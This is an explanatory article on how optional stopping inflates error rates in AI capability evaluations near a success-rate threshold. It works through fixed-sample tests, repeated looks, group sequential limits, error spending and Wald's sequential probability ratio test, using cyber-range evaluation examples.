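# Optional stopping and anytime-valid inference for AI capability evaluation runs

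## Evaluation runs, thresholds and the claims they support

An AI capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a particular task, such as breaking into a computer network without human help. Evaluators give the model the task many times, count how often it succeeds, and compare the result with a threshold they chose beforehand. Many also watch the results as they come in and use them to decide whether to continue, which statisticians call optional stopping. This saves time and money, but it raises the error rates of ordinary significance tests and confidence intervals, which assume that the decision to stop doesn't depend on the results. Anytime-valid inference is a group of statistical methods that keep their stated error rates no matter when or why data collection ends.

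### Runs and success rates

A run is one complete attempt by a model at a task, and it ends in success or failure. A run takes seconds when the task is an exam question, but far longer when the model works as an agent, meaning it issues commands, reads the output and chooses its next step. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, keeps simulated computer networks called cyber ranges for evaluating models as agents.

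The same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on an AISI corporate network range in 6 of 10 attempts and succeeded on an AISI industrial control system range in 3 of 10.

Repeated runs differ partly because a language model's output is deliberately randomized. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs with identical instructions may therefore diverge within a sentence. In an agent run the divergence grows, because a different first command returns different information, which leads to a different second command. Evaluators can set a parameter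 called temperature to zero so that the software always takes the most probable token, but METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, reports in an example protocol for autonomy evaluations that success can still vary widely between repeated runs. In METR's experience, this setting also seemed to make performance worse.

Evaluators want to know the success rate, which is the probability that a model in a given configuration succeeds on a run. A configuration is a specific combination of prompt, tools, scaffold (the software that turns a model into an agent) and budget. Evaluators cannot observe the success rate directly. Three successes in 10 runs could easily come from a model with a true success rate of 15% or 50%.

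### Why decisions hang on thresholds

A threshold links a model's success rate to decisions that are mostly yes or no, such as whether to release the model or lock down its weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that most of the AI developers' published policies it compares describe dangerous capability levels, which developers check evaluation results against. In California, the statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they define and assess such thresholds and how they act on the results.

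Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a current example, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model, without countermeasures, could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for instance by assisting a cyberattack. Google also sets lower alert thresholds, which a model should reach before the critical level. If an assessment finds that a model has reached none of the levels in the framework, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment. If a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the critical level is and draws up a response plan, usually with tighter security for the model's weights and safeguards on its use. The plan may also raise the alert threshold if Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level.

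That last provision makes sense for an early warning, but it causes a statistical problem because an error rate is meaningful only for a fixed threshold. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue that everyone involved should agree on thresholds in the design phase and not debate them during the evaluation.

Google's alert thresholds may draw on expert judgement as well as test scores, so they do not reduce to a single percentage. A statistical treatment needs a number, so the running example uses the simplest case, which is one task with a threshold of a 10% success rate per run. Even that rate can be dangerous, because an attacker who can retry at will, and whose attempts are independent, has about a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 attempts. METR makes the opposite point about routine tasks that an agent must chain together, since a model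 that completes each step only 10% of the time will almost never finish a chain of dozens. The right threshold depends on the threat and cannot be determined by statistical methods alone.

### Positive claims, negative claims and inconclusive results

A positive claim is that the success rate is above the threshold, and a negative claim is that it is below. An evaluation is inconclusive if it ends without enough evidence for either claim.

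Developers usually hope to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, write that Google DeepMind would typically use dangerous capability evaluations to argue this, and therefore that the model needs no mitigations. Gekker and colleagues point out that an evaluation that misses a dangerous capability can lead to decisions with significant risk, while one that is too strict brings needless restrictions and, in time, a loss of trust in evaluations.

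An inconclusive result does not show that a model is below a threshold, though it is easily mistaken for that claim. OpenAI observed the distinction in its handling of Astra, a model it was preparing for release in 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that after a few days of internal evaluations the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which defines that level, requires safeguards for such a model even during development, whatever the plans for release. (The company has since begun to rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).) Without waiting for a firmer answer, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On September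 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold. The August judgement drew on expert assessments as well as test results, so no single success rate decided it. Still, an evaluator would want this sequence, in which an inconclusive result triggered precautions and more data then led to a positive claim.

### Testing a claim with a fixed number of runs

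Suppose an evaluator decides in advance to collect exactly 50 runs and to look at the results only at the end. Suppose also that the runs are independent and have the same success rate.

To make the positive claim, the evaluator tries to reject its opposite, the null hypothesis that the success rate is 10% or less. A model with a success rate of exactly 10% would succeed in 5 of 50 runs on average, but the count varies by chance. The probability of exactly k successes is C(50, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(50−k), where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs succeed. If the model succeeds 10 times, the evaluator adds these probabilities for k from 10 to 50 and gets 0.025. This sum is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis holds. The calculation uses 10% because, of all the rates the null hypothesis allows, it is the one most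 likely to produce so many successes. A p-value of 0.025 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 2.5% chance of being true.

The error rate of a procedure is the probability that it makes a false claim. Evaluators agree on a maximum error rate, called alpha and often 5%, and make a claim only when the p-value is at most alpha. With 50 runs, 9 successes give a p-value of 5.8%, so the positive claim needs at least 10. For the negative claim, the null hypothesis is that the success rate is 10% or more, and small counts are the extreme results. One success gives a p-value of 3.4% and two give 11%, so evaluators can make the negative claim only after 0 or 1 successes, and 2 to 9 successes are inconclusive.

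That is a wide middle. The table gives the probability of each outcome for models with different true success rates.

| True success rate | Negative claim | Inconclusive | Positive claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73.6% | 26.4% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 27.9% | 72.0% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 94.2% | 2.5% |
| 20% | under 0.1% | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| 30% | under 0.1% | 4.0% | 96.0% |

False claims are rare, but evaluations support the negative claim only 28% of the time for a model at half the threshold, and the positive claim only 56% of the time for a model at twice the threshold. Smaller samples support the correct claim less often. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on the industrial range, which is three times the 10% threshold (AISI did not use this threshold). A model with a true success rate of exactly 10% would do at least as well 7% of the time, so the result is inconclusive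 at an alpha of 5%. Its 6 successes in 10 attempts on the corporate network support the positive claim, with a p-value below 0.02%.

A confidence interval presents the same evidence as a range of success rates. If evaluators repeated the whole evaluation many times and computed a 95% interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate. This defining property is called coverage. For 6 successes in 50 runs, the standard exact interval goes from 4.5% to 24.3%, which includes 10%, so the result is inconclusive. For 10 successes, it goes from just above 10% to 33.7%, which supports the claim that the true success rate is above 10%.

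Tests and intervals can disagree in borderline cases. After 1 success in 50, the 95% interval extends up to 10.7%, which includes the threshold, although the test above permitted the negative claim. They disagree because the interval allows up to a 2.5% chance of error in each direction, while the test allows up to 5% in one direction. An evaluator who cares only about the upper end can compute a one-sided limit instead, here 9.1%, but has to choose between the two before seeing the data.

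Whether 95% is strict enough is a matter of judgement. METR defends it by arguing that most of the uncertainty is about whether the threshold is in the right place, so moving to 99% would add little to overall confidence. But it accepts that capabilities with a high potential for catastrophe may require much more than 95%.

All these figures assume that the sample size would have been 50 whatever the early results were. The p-value adds up the probabilities of results that 50 runs could have produced. An evaluator who would have stopped at 20 runs if the early results looked good, or continued to 80 if they looked bad, had a different set of possible results, so that sum no longer applies.

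### Three decisions called stopping

In evaluation work, "stopping" can mean ending the collection of runs, ending a single run, or ending the search for a better way to run the model. The theory of optional stopping mainly concerns the first, where an evaluator who has some results decides whether to report them or collect more. The stopping rule is the rule that governs this choice, whether or not it is written down.

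A single run ends when the model finishes, gives up or reaches a limit on tokens, time or money. This limit changes the success rate itself. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens per run and might reach 30% with 50 million. With the 10% threshold, a flawless test would support the negative claim at the smaller budget and the positive claim at the larger one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* notes that if success is still climbing when the tokens run out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

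Evaluators also have to decide when to stop elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools, scaffolding, fine-tuning or more computation. METR regards a month of failed attempts by a developer's own team as moderately good evidence that nobody else will find large gains without a large effort, but notes that the team may have missed an easy trick. More runs cannot rule this out, because they only reduce uncertainty about the configuration under test. A negative claim about that configuration does not apply to a better one that nobody tried.

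### Why evaluators want to stop early

Repetition is expensive even for short tasks. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, calculates that a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and 5 repetitions per item needs a million calls to a single model. For agents, even one run can be expensive. In AISI's hardest cyber range, a fortified company network, the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). For the older GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429. At those medians, 50 runs of GPT-6 Astra would cost about $21,000 and take almost 89 days if run one after another. Running them in parallel would take less time but cost the same.

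AISI's *Optimal stopping* observes that evaluations are getting longer while quick release cycles leave less time for them, and that a sample size fixed in advance cannot be adjusted as results come in. In one evaluation, GPT-6.2 Astra completed the range in all 12 of its runs, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, although a setup error had started it further inside the network than AISI intended. A model with a 10% success rate under the same conditions would succeed in all 12 runs about once in a trillion evaluations. An evaluator who had planned 50 runs would have no good reason to do the other 38 just to test whether the success rate was above 10%.

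Inconclusive results can tempt evaluators to keep testing until the results improve. METR's protocol covers the case where an evaluator needs 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, but the confidence interval still includes the threshold after one run of each task. The evaluator may either treat the model as above the threshold or keep rerunning all the tasks until the interval lies below it, as long as the calculation corrects for early stopping. Without this correction, each new round would give a model that is actually above the threshold another chance to pass.

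## How choosing when to stop changes the error rate

Suppose an evaluator watches the results arrive, stops as soon as the observed share of successes exceeds 10%, and declares that the model's true success rate is above 10%. Any success in the first nine runs triggers this rule, because 1 success in 9 runs is a share of 11%. A model with a true success rate of 5% fails nine times in a row with probability 0.95^9, or 63%. In the other 37% of evaluations, the evaluator makes a false positive claim before the tenth run. For a model with a true success rate of exactly 10%, this happens in 1 − 0.9^9, or about 61%, of evaluations.

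Comparing the share with 10% is a crude test, but most of the errors come from looking early. An evaluator who made the same comparison only once, after 50 runs, would wrongly declare the 5% model above the threshold less than 4% of the time.

The danger continues after the ninth run, since 2 successes in 19 runs or 3 in 29 also exceed 10%. If each success counts as +9 and each failure as −1, the total is positive exactly when the share of successes exceeds 10%. For the 5% model, the total falls by 0.5 per run on average, and the probability that it ever becomes positive is 9/19, or 47%. For a model at exactly 10%, the total stays the same on average but is certain to become positive eventually. An evaluator willing to keep running indefinitely would therefore always declare that model above the threshold.

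### Repeated significance tests

Repeating a significance test until it supports a claim makes false claims more likely, even though a single test would not support a claim from 1 success in 9 runs. Suppose a model's success rate is exactly 10%, and an evaluator uses a one-sided test with an alpha of 5% to test the claim that the rate is above 10%. An evaluator who tests once, after 50 runs, makes a false claim 2.5% of the time. Testing after every 10 of those runs and stopping at the first p-value of 5% or less raises this to 7.8%. Testing after every run raises it to 13.5%.

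The error rate rises because each look finds some evaluations that are significant by chance at that point but would not be at later looks. Five successes in the first 20 runs give a p-value of 4.3%, enough for a positive claim. If the evaluator had continued and seen 3 more successes in the next 30 runs, the total of 8 in 50 would have been inconclusive. But an evaluator who stops at run 20 never collects those later runs, so the claim stands.

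In 1969, the statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how much choosing when to stop changes the error rate. They considered an investigator who runs a two-sided test at the 5% level after each new observation when there is no real effect. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reproduces some of their error rates.

| Number of looks | Continuous measurements | Yes/no results |
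|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

For continuous measurements, two looks give an error rate of 8.3% and five give 14.2%. The rates for yes/no results are lower because a few such results cannot be extreme enough to reject the null hypothesis. If both answers are equally likely under the null, five identical results have a two-sided p-value of 6.25%. Evaluation runs scored as success or failure produce yes/no results, so the right-hand column is the better guide for them, although the exact rates depend on the threshold.

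Later work agrees with these figures. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated a two-group study and found that 100 uncorrected looks produced false positives 37.6% of the time. McPherson had described the problem to doctors in a two-page note in 1974. In *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, Gluud and Thorlund (2025) credit the note with making the problem understandable to non-statisticians. The note also listed stricter limits for each look that bring the overall error rate back to 5%.

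Repeated looks raise the error rate less than the same number of independent tests would, because each look reuses all the earlier data, as the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* explains. If the result after 40 runs is unremarkable, the result after 41 will probably be unremarkable too. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time, about twice the rate in the table.

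Ramdas and Wang (2025) formalize the problem in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*. If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value after n runs, P_n, has probability at most alpha of being alpha or less, for every n fixed in advance. This guarantee does not carry over to P_T, where T is the first run at which the p-value is alpha or less, because T depends on the results. P_T is at most alpha whenever the evaluator stops, so the error rate is the probability of ever stopping.

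### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

With no limit on the number of runs, that probability is usually 100%. Ramdas and Wang note that this is traditionally called "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

Suppose an evaluator tests after 100 runs, then after 10,000, then after a million. At each later test, 99% of the data are new, so the earlier results hardly matter and the evaluator gets almost a fresh 5% chance of a false claim. If the testing continues indefinitely, a false claim is certain eventually. But each test needs a hundred times as many runs as the one before, which is why the error rate climbs so slowly after the first few dozen looks.

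Let Z_n be the difference between the observed share of successes and the true success rate after n runs, measured in standard errors (the typical size of the chance variation in the share). By the law of the iterated logarithm, the upper limit (limit superior) of Z_n / √(2 ln ln n) is 1 with probability 1. Since √(2 ln ln n) grows without bound, Z_n will eventually exceed any fixed limit. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when Z_n is above about 1.645, so a test repeated after every run will eventually reject a null hypothesis that is true. Likewise, an evaluator who continues until an ordinary 95% confidence interval excludes 10% will eventually stop, even if the true success rate is 10%.

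The statistician I. J. Good considered this objection to p-values more theoretical than practical. In a comment quoted by Science 2.0, he pointed out that the iterated logarithm grows so slowly that an investigator might have to sample for billions of years to be reasonably sure of reaching three standard errors. The arithmetic supports this, since √(2 ln ln n) is only about 2.3 after a million runs and reaches 3 at about 10^39. But Good's reassurance depends on the strict limit of three standard errors. At the usual 5% level, the error rate is several times too high within 50 or 100 looks and keeps growing. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on experiments that compare versions of a website, found by simulation that every stopping policy it tried had more than doubled the nominal error rate by 10,000 observations.

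### Stopping once a model looks safe

Evaluators who hope to show that a model lacks a capability can make the same mistake in the other direction, and the crude rule is even worse here. If they stop as soon as the observed share of successes falls below 10%, a failure on the first run is enough, because it makes the share zero. If the model actually succeeds half the time, they have a 50% chance of wrongly concluding after one run that its success rate is below 10%.

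A significance test again reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. To claim at an alpha of 5% that a model's success rate is below 10%, the evaluator needs 29 runs with no successes, 46 with at most one, or 61 with at most two. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10% would pass a single test after 50 runs 3.4% of the time. If the evaluator tests after every run and stops at the first passing result, the model would pass 7.2% of the time within 50 runs and 11.5% within 100. Evaluators who followed METR's protocol would run this risk if they left out its correction for early stopping.

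Most of these errors involve models close to the threshold. For a model with a success rate of 15%, testing after every run up to 50 quadruples the probability of a false negative claim, from 0.3% to 1.2%, though it is still small. How much the increase matters depends on how many models the evaluators test and what they do with those that pass.

An evaluator who stops as soon as the results favor a claim will make that claim falsely too often. For example, a developer who wants to release a model and stops at the first reassuring result will make too many false negative claims. Similarly, a research team that stops at the first alarming result, perhaps because it would make a striking paper, will make too many false positive claims. Stopping early for one claim does not raise the error rate of the other, provided the evaluator tests the other claim only once, at the planned end. Stopping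 early because a model looks safe can prevent positive claims that the full 50 runs would have supported, including some true ones, but it cannot add any.

### A few more runs after a near miss

Some evaluators don't check the results until the planned runs are finished, but then add more runs if the result narrowly misses significance. Ludbrook describes laboratory researchers who, when their results are not quite significant, do a few more experiments and test again, repeating this until they get a significant result or give up.

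Suppose an evaluator plans 50 runs and gets 9 successes, one too few for a positive claim. One more success in the next six runs would bring the p-value below 5%, and a model with a success rate of exactly 10% will succeed at least once in six runs 47% of the time. Similarly, two successes in 50 runs are one too many for a negative claim, but 11 more failures in a row would bring the p-value to 4.9%. A model at exactly 10% fails 11 times in a row 31% of the time.

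A single extension has a limited effect on the overall error rate because near misses are rare. If the evaluator adds as many as six runs, but only after exactly 9 successes, the error rate for the positive claim rises from 2.5% to 4.0%. It stays under 5% only because success counts are whole numbers, which makes the original test stricter than its stated alpha. Testing at 50 runs and again after every further run up to 100 gives an error rate of about 9%.

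Researchers still need a correction if they use a near miss to calculate a new sample size, collect that many observations and then treat the second analysis as definitive. Ludbrook also mentions an argument that they don't, but it leaves out the first test. If that test had been significant, the researchers would have stopped and made their claim, so a true null hypothesis had two chances to be rejected.

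### Why estimates from early stops are too extreme

Early stopping also distorts the estimated success rate, even when the claim is true. In the simplest case, an evaluator stops at the first success and reports 1 divided by the number of runs. If the model's true success rate is 10%, these estimates average 26%. A first success on run 1 or 2 gives an estimate of 100% or 50%, and the estimates from late first successes are not far enough below 10% to offset these.

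Significance tests produce a similar distortion because only extreme results are significant early on. A positive claim needs at least 2 successes in 3 runs (67%), 3 in 8 (38%), 4 in 14 (29%) or 5 in 20 (25%). A model with a true success rate of 15% is above the threshold, but an evaluator who stops at run 20 with a positive claim must report at least 25%. The earliest possible negative claim comes after 29 straight failures, when the observed success rate is zero.

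The best-known measurement of this effect in practice comes from medicine. In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) compared 424 clinical trials that had not stopped early with 91 trials of the same 63 questions that investigators had stopped early because the treatment seemed to work. For each trial they calculated the relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it, so a lower number means a larger benefit. They then divided the relative risk in the stopped trials by the relative risk in the others.

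The average ratio was 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.77. If a treatment cut the risk by 20% in the completed trials, the stopped trials would on average show a cut of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together did not show a statistically significant benefit.

The exaggeration was greatest in trials with little data. The ratio was 0.37 in stopped trials with fewer than 200 outcome events (such as deaths or heart attacks), 0.65 in those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 in those with more than 500. About three quarters of the stopped trials had a stopping rule planned in advance, but once Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events, the rule made no significant difference to the exaggeration. A planned rule can keep the error rate of a claim at 5% and still leave the estimate too high. Evaluations near a 10% threshold often end with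 5 or 10 successes, far fewer events than most of these trials had. The ratios don't apply to evaluations, however, because the trials compared two treatments and an evaluation compares one success rate with a fixed number.

Several statisticians objected to the comparison. Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) argued in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* that it sorted trials by their own results, which made a difference between the groups inevitable. In a letter published alongside theirs, Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes argued that estimates from trials stopped early have negligible bias on average, and that leaving those trials out of a combined analysis would itself cause bias. Bassler's group replied with a second comparison that included the stopped trials in the reference group. The ratio was then 0.85, a smaller but still substantial exaggeration.

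The two sides were largely talking about different averages. For example, suppose many evaluators test a model with a true success rate of 20%. Each checks the results after 20 runs, stops if there are at least 5 successes, and otherwise continues to 50 runs.

| Evaluations | Share of all evaluations | Average reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at 20 runs | 37% | 29.4% |
| Continued to 50 runs | 63% | 17.8% |
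| All | 100% | 22.1% |

Averaged over all evaluations, the bias is only about 2 percentage points, close to what the critics had in mind. If someone pools all the runs, so that longer evaluations count for more, the expected number of successes is exactly 20% of the expected number of runs. But a reader with a single report that stopped at run 20 should expect its estimate to be about 9 points too high, which is the problem that worried Bassler and colleagues. Their average is more relevant to a threshold decision that rests on one evaluation. Another group of critics, Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming, accepted that stopping early tends to produce overestimates and pointed out that statistical corrections exist, although investigators use them less often than they should.

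### Stopping for reasons unrelated to the results

An evaluation can also end early for reasons unrelated to the model's performance. Suppose an evaluator plans 50 runs but completes only 37 before losing access to the model on a date fixed in advance. An ordinary test with a sample size of 37 keeps its error rate, though it has less power than the planned test. The date didn't depend on the results, so among evaluations that end at 37 runs for this reason, the number of successes varies just as it would if the evaluator had planned 37 runs from the start.

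It can be hard to tell whether stopping depends on the results. Good joked that, at a suitable point in an experiment, a statistician could cheat by claiming to have a train to catch. Evaluators are using optional stopping if they enforce a deadline when the results look good and extend it when they don't, or if a manager increases their budget after seeing disappointing results. Patra and Jha treat a sample size chosen in response to the data as a form of monitoring, even if nobody decided to stop.

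A fixed token budget can also make the sample size depend on the results, even if no one looks at them. If failed runs tend to use their full token allowance while successful runs finish early, the budget covers more runs when the model does well. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the number of runs and budgeting enough for all of them to reach their limit.

Suppose two evaluators each complete 50 runs and get the same data. The first never looked at the results early, while the second planned to stop at a good early result but never saw one. The second evaluator has a higher error rate. Many Bayesian statisticians think such unrealized plans should not affect the conclusion. But anyone who relies on ordinary p-values needs to know the plans, and Ramdas and Wang note that scientific articles rarely report them and that the data alone may not reveal them.

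## Planned interim looks and the sequential probability ratio test

Evaluators can check results early and still keep their error rate at alpha if they require stronger evidence than they would in an ordinary test. One way is to schedule a few looks and set a stricter significance threshold for each, as medical researchers do in clinical trials. Another is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which allows a decision after every run.

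### Five planned looks

A group sequential design fixes the number of looks in advance. At each look the evaluator calculates a z-score, the number of standard errors by which the observed share of successes exceeds the threshold. A single test with an alpha of 2.5%, the usual choice for one-sided tests in medicine, rejects the null hypothesis when the z-score is at least 1.960. With several looks, the limits must be higher to keep the chance of crossing any of them under the null hypothesis at 2.5%.

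In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same raised limit at every look. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed starting with a very strict limit and dividing that first limit by √k at look k. The table gives both sets of limits for five looks, taken from *Interim Monitoring*, lecture notes from SISCER, a University of Washington summer institute in statistics. The numbers in parentheses show how many successes an evaluator in the running example needs at each look to claim that a model's success rate is above 10%.

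| Runs completed | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.413 (5) | 4.562 (8) |
| 20 | 2.413 (7) | 3.226 (8) |
| 30 | 2.413 (8) | 2.634 (9) |
| 40 | 2.413 (10) | 2.281 (10) |
| 50 | 2.413 (12) | 2.040 (11) |

The success counts are based on exact p-values because z-scores are unreliable for samples this small. For example, Pocock's limit corresponds to a p-value of 0.79%, and 12 is the smallest number of successes in 50 runs with a p-value that low. For a model with a true success rate of exactly 10%, the chances of reaching the required count at each of the five looks add up to about 2.0% for Pocock's design and 1.7% for O'Brien and Fleming's, so both keep the error rate below 2.5%.

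Looking early requires a stricter test at the end. After 50 runs, a single test needs 10 successes, O'Brien and Fleming's design needs 11 and Pocock's needs 12. To compensate, researchers have to plan a larger maximum sample. In an example from SISCER, a trial without early looks needs 165 patients per group. Four looks raise this to 168 with O'Brien–Fleming-type limits and to 195 with limits of the type used in Pocock's design, which Pocock later recommended against.

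But Pocock's lower early limits make early stops more likely. *Sequential Analysis* works through a study that needs 172 participants with a single test. With two looks and Pocock-type limits, the maximum rises to 190, but the study uses only 132 on average if the effect is as large as the researchers expect. With O'Brien–Fleming-type limits, the maximum stays at 172 and the average is 149. If there is no effect, neither design saves much, because both allow early stopping only when a test detects an effect. The Pocock-type study uses 186 participants on average in that case.

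Early looks are also of little use for showing that a success rate is below a threshold of around 10%. Even 40 failures in a row give a p-value of 1.5%, which is too high to stop at the fourth look under either design.

### Error spending and unplanned looks

Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's limits assume evenly spaced looks, and their number must be known at the start. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed both restrictions by treating alpha as a budget. The researcher chooses a function α*(t), which gives the total error allowed by the time a fraction t of the planned data has arrived. A popular choice is

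α*(t) = 2[1 − Φ(z/√t)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is 2.241 for an alpha of 2.5%. This function spends almost nothing early on. After 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 of 50 runs, the total spent is 0.00005%, 0.04%, 0.4%, 1.2% and 2.5%. The resulting limits are 4.877, 3.357, 2.680, 2.290 and 2.031, close to O'Brien and Fleming's. Another function, α ln(1 + (e − 1)t), imitates Pocock's design and has already spent 0.7% after the first 10 runs.

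The researcher calculates each limit only when the look takes place. In SISCER's example, investigators plan a trial that will end after 200 deaths and happen to look after 58 and 110. At the first look, t is 0.29 and the function allows an error of 0.003%, which gives a limit of 4.001. At the second look, t is 0.55 and the function allows a total error of 0.25%. A limit of 2.807 makes the chance of crossing at either look equal to that total. The final limit is 1.974.

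This flexibility requires the timing of the looks to be independent of the results, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* states. An evaluator may look after 23 runs because a meeting is on Thursday. But if the evaluator checks the running total every day and holds an official look when it seems promising, the analysis corrects for only one look even though the evaluator has looked every day.

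An unplanned look causes a different problem in each design. With Pocock's limits, a sixth look requires a limit of 2.453 at every look, but the evaluator has already used 2.413 at the first five. With error spending, the evaluator can add a look before the end and recalculate the remaining limits, provided the results did not prompt the extra look. But the final look at run 50 uses up the error budget. If the evaluator has 10 successes at that point, one too few, and adds 10 runs to try again, any limit that the model could cross at run 60 pushes the total error above what the plan allowed.

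### Wald's likelihood ratio

Wald's sequential probability ratio test needs no schedule of interim looks. The US National Defense Research Committee considered it useful enough to keep secret during the Second World War, and Wald published it in June 1945 in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

The evaluator first picks two success rates to compare, here 10% and 30%. After each run, the evaluator calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the true rate is 30%, divided by their probability if it is 10%. The ratio starts at 1. A success is three times as probable at 30% as at 10%, so it multiplies the ratio by 3. A failure has probability 0.7 at 30% and 0.9 at 10%, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. After s successes and f failures, the ratio is about 3^s × 0.78^f.

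Alpha (α) is the accepted risk of choosing 30% when the true rate is 10%, and beta (β) is the accepted risk of choosing 10% when the true rate is 30%. Wald's rule is to stop and choose 30% when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, stop and choose 10% when it falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise do another run. With both error rates at 5%, the limits are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053.

Three straight successes bring the ratio to 27 and end the test. Failures take longer because each one is weaker evidence. Eleven in a row bring the ratio down to 0.063, and the twelfth brings it to 0.049. For mixed results, an evaluator can work out all the stopping points before the first run:

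| Successes so far | Choose 30% if the model gets there by run | Choose 10% if the model is still there at run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12 |
| 1 | – | 18 |
| 2 | – | 23 |
| 3 | 4 | 28 |
| 4 | 9 | 34 |
| 5 | 15 | 39 |
| 6 | 20 | 44 |

The table continues indefinitely in the same pattern, with one more success for every five or six runs.

### Why the limits control the errors

The proof is short, and *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives it in a few lines. Consider every sequence of results that ends the test at the upper limit A. By definition, each of these sequences is at least A times as probable at 30% as at 10%. Adding them all up, the probability of ending at the upper limit must also be at least A times as high at 30% as at 10%. If α′ and β′ are the error rates that the test actually has, this means that 1 − β′ ≥ Aα′, or

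α′ ≤ (1 − β′)/A.

The same argument for the lower limit B gives β′ ≤ B(1 − α′). The argument holds however often the evaluator looks, because the sum covers every point at which the test could stop.

Wald got his two limits by treating the two inequalities as equations and solving for A and B. The limits would be exact if the ratio always landed on one of them, but in practice it jumps past, as when a third success takes it from 9 to 27. This is called overshoot. Because of it, Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, Wald's limits guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than α + β. Either rate alone can be slightly above its target, up to α/(1 − β) for false positives and β/(1 − α) for misses.

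With both targets at 5%, neither error rate can exceed 5.3%. In the comparison of 10% with 30%, the actual error rates are 3.4% and 4.5%, so the overshoot makes the test stricter than planned here. Error rates can exceed their targets by more when beta is larger. With an alpha of 5% and a beta of 20%, Wald's upper limit is 16, and *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026) notes that this limit alone only keeps the false positive rate below 6.25%, which matters if an evaluator ignores the lower limit and continues the test.

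Evaluators who want a guaranteed bound on each error rate can instead use 1/α and β as the limits, which are 20 and 0.05 here. Three straight successes or twelve straight failures still end the test, though some mixed sequences take longer. *AgentAssay* (2026), which applies the SPRT to testing whether an AI agent has become less reliable, uses Wald's original limits and states that they keep both error rates below their targets, but by Fischer and Ramdas's argument this isn't true in general.

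### How many runs the test takes

The average length follows from Wald's identity, by which the average total change in the logarithm of the ratio equals the average change per run multiplied by the average number of runs. Each success adds ln 3 = 1.099 to the logarithm, and each failure subtracts 0.251. If the true rate is 10%, the average change per run is 0.1 × 1.099 − 0.9 × 0.251 = −0.116.

If the test ends exactly on its limits, the total is −2.944 in 95% of evaluations and +2.944 in the other 5%, an average of −2.65. Dividing by the average change per run, −0.116, gives an average of about 23 runs. If the true rate is 30%, the average change is +0.154 and the test takes about 17 runs on average. Both figures are a little low because the calculation leaves out overshoot. The exact averages are about 25 and 20.

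A fixed-length test needs 41 runs to keep both error rates at 5%. Ramdas and Wang report a similar reduction for a coin that lands heads either 50% or 60% of the time. The best fixed-length test needs 280 tosses, while the SPRT averages 138 or 139, depending on which rate is true.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that, whichever of the two hypotheses is true, the SPRT needs no more observations on average than any other test whose two error rates are at least as low. The MIT notes describe this result as unexpectedly strong, since one might have expected that a test could use fewer runs under one hypothesis by using more under the other.

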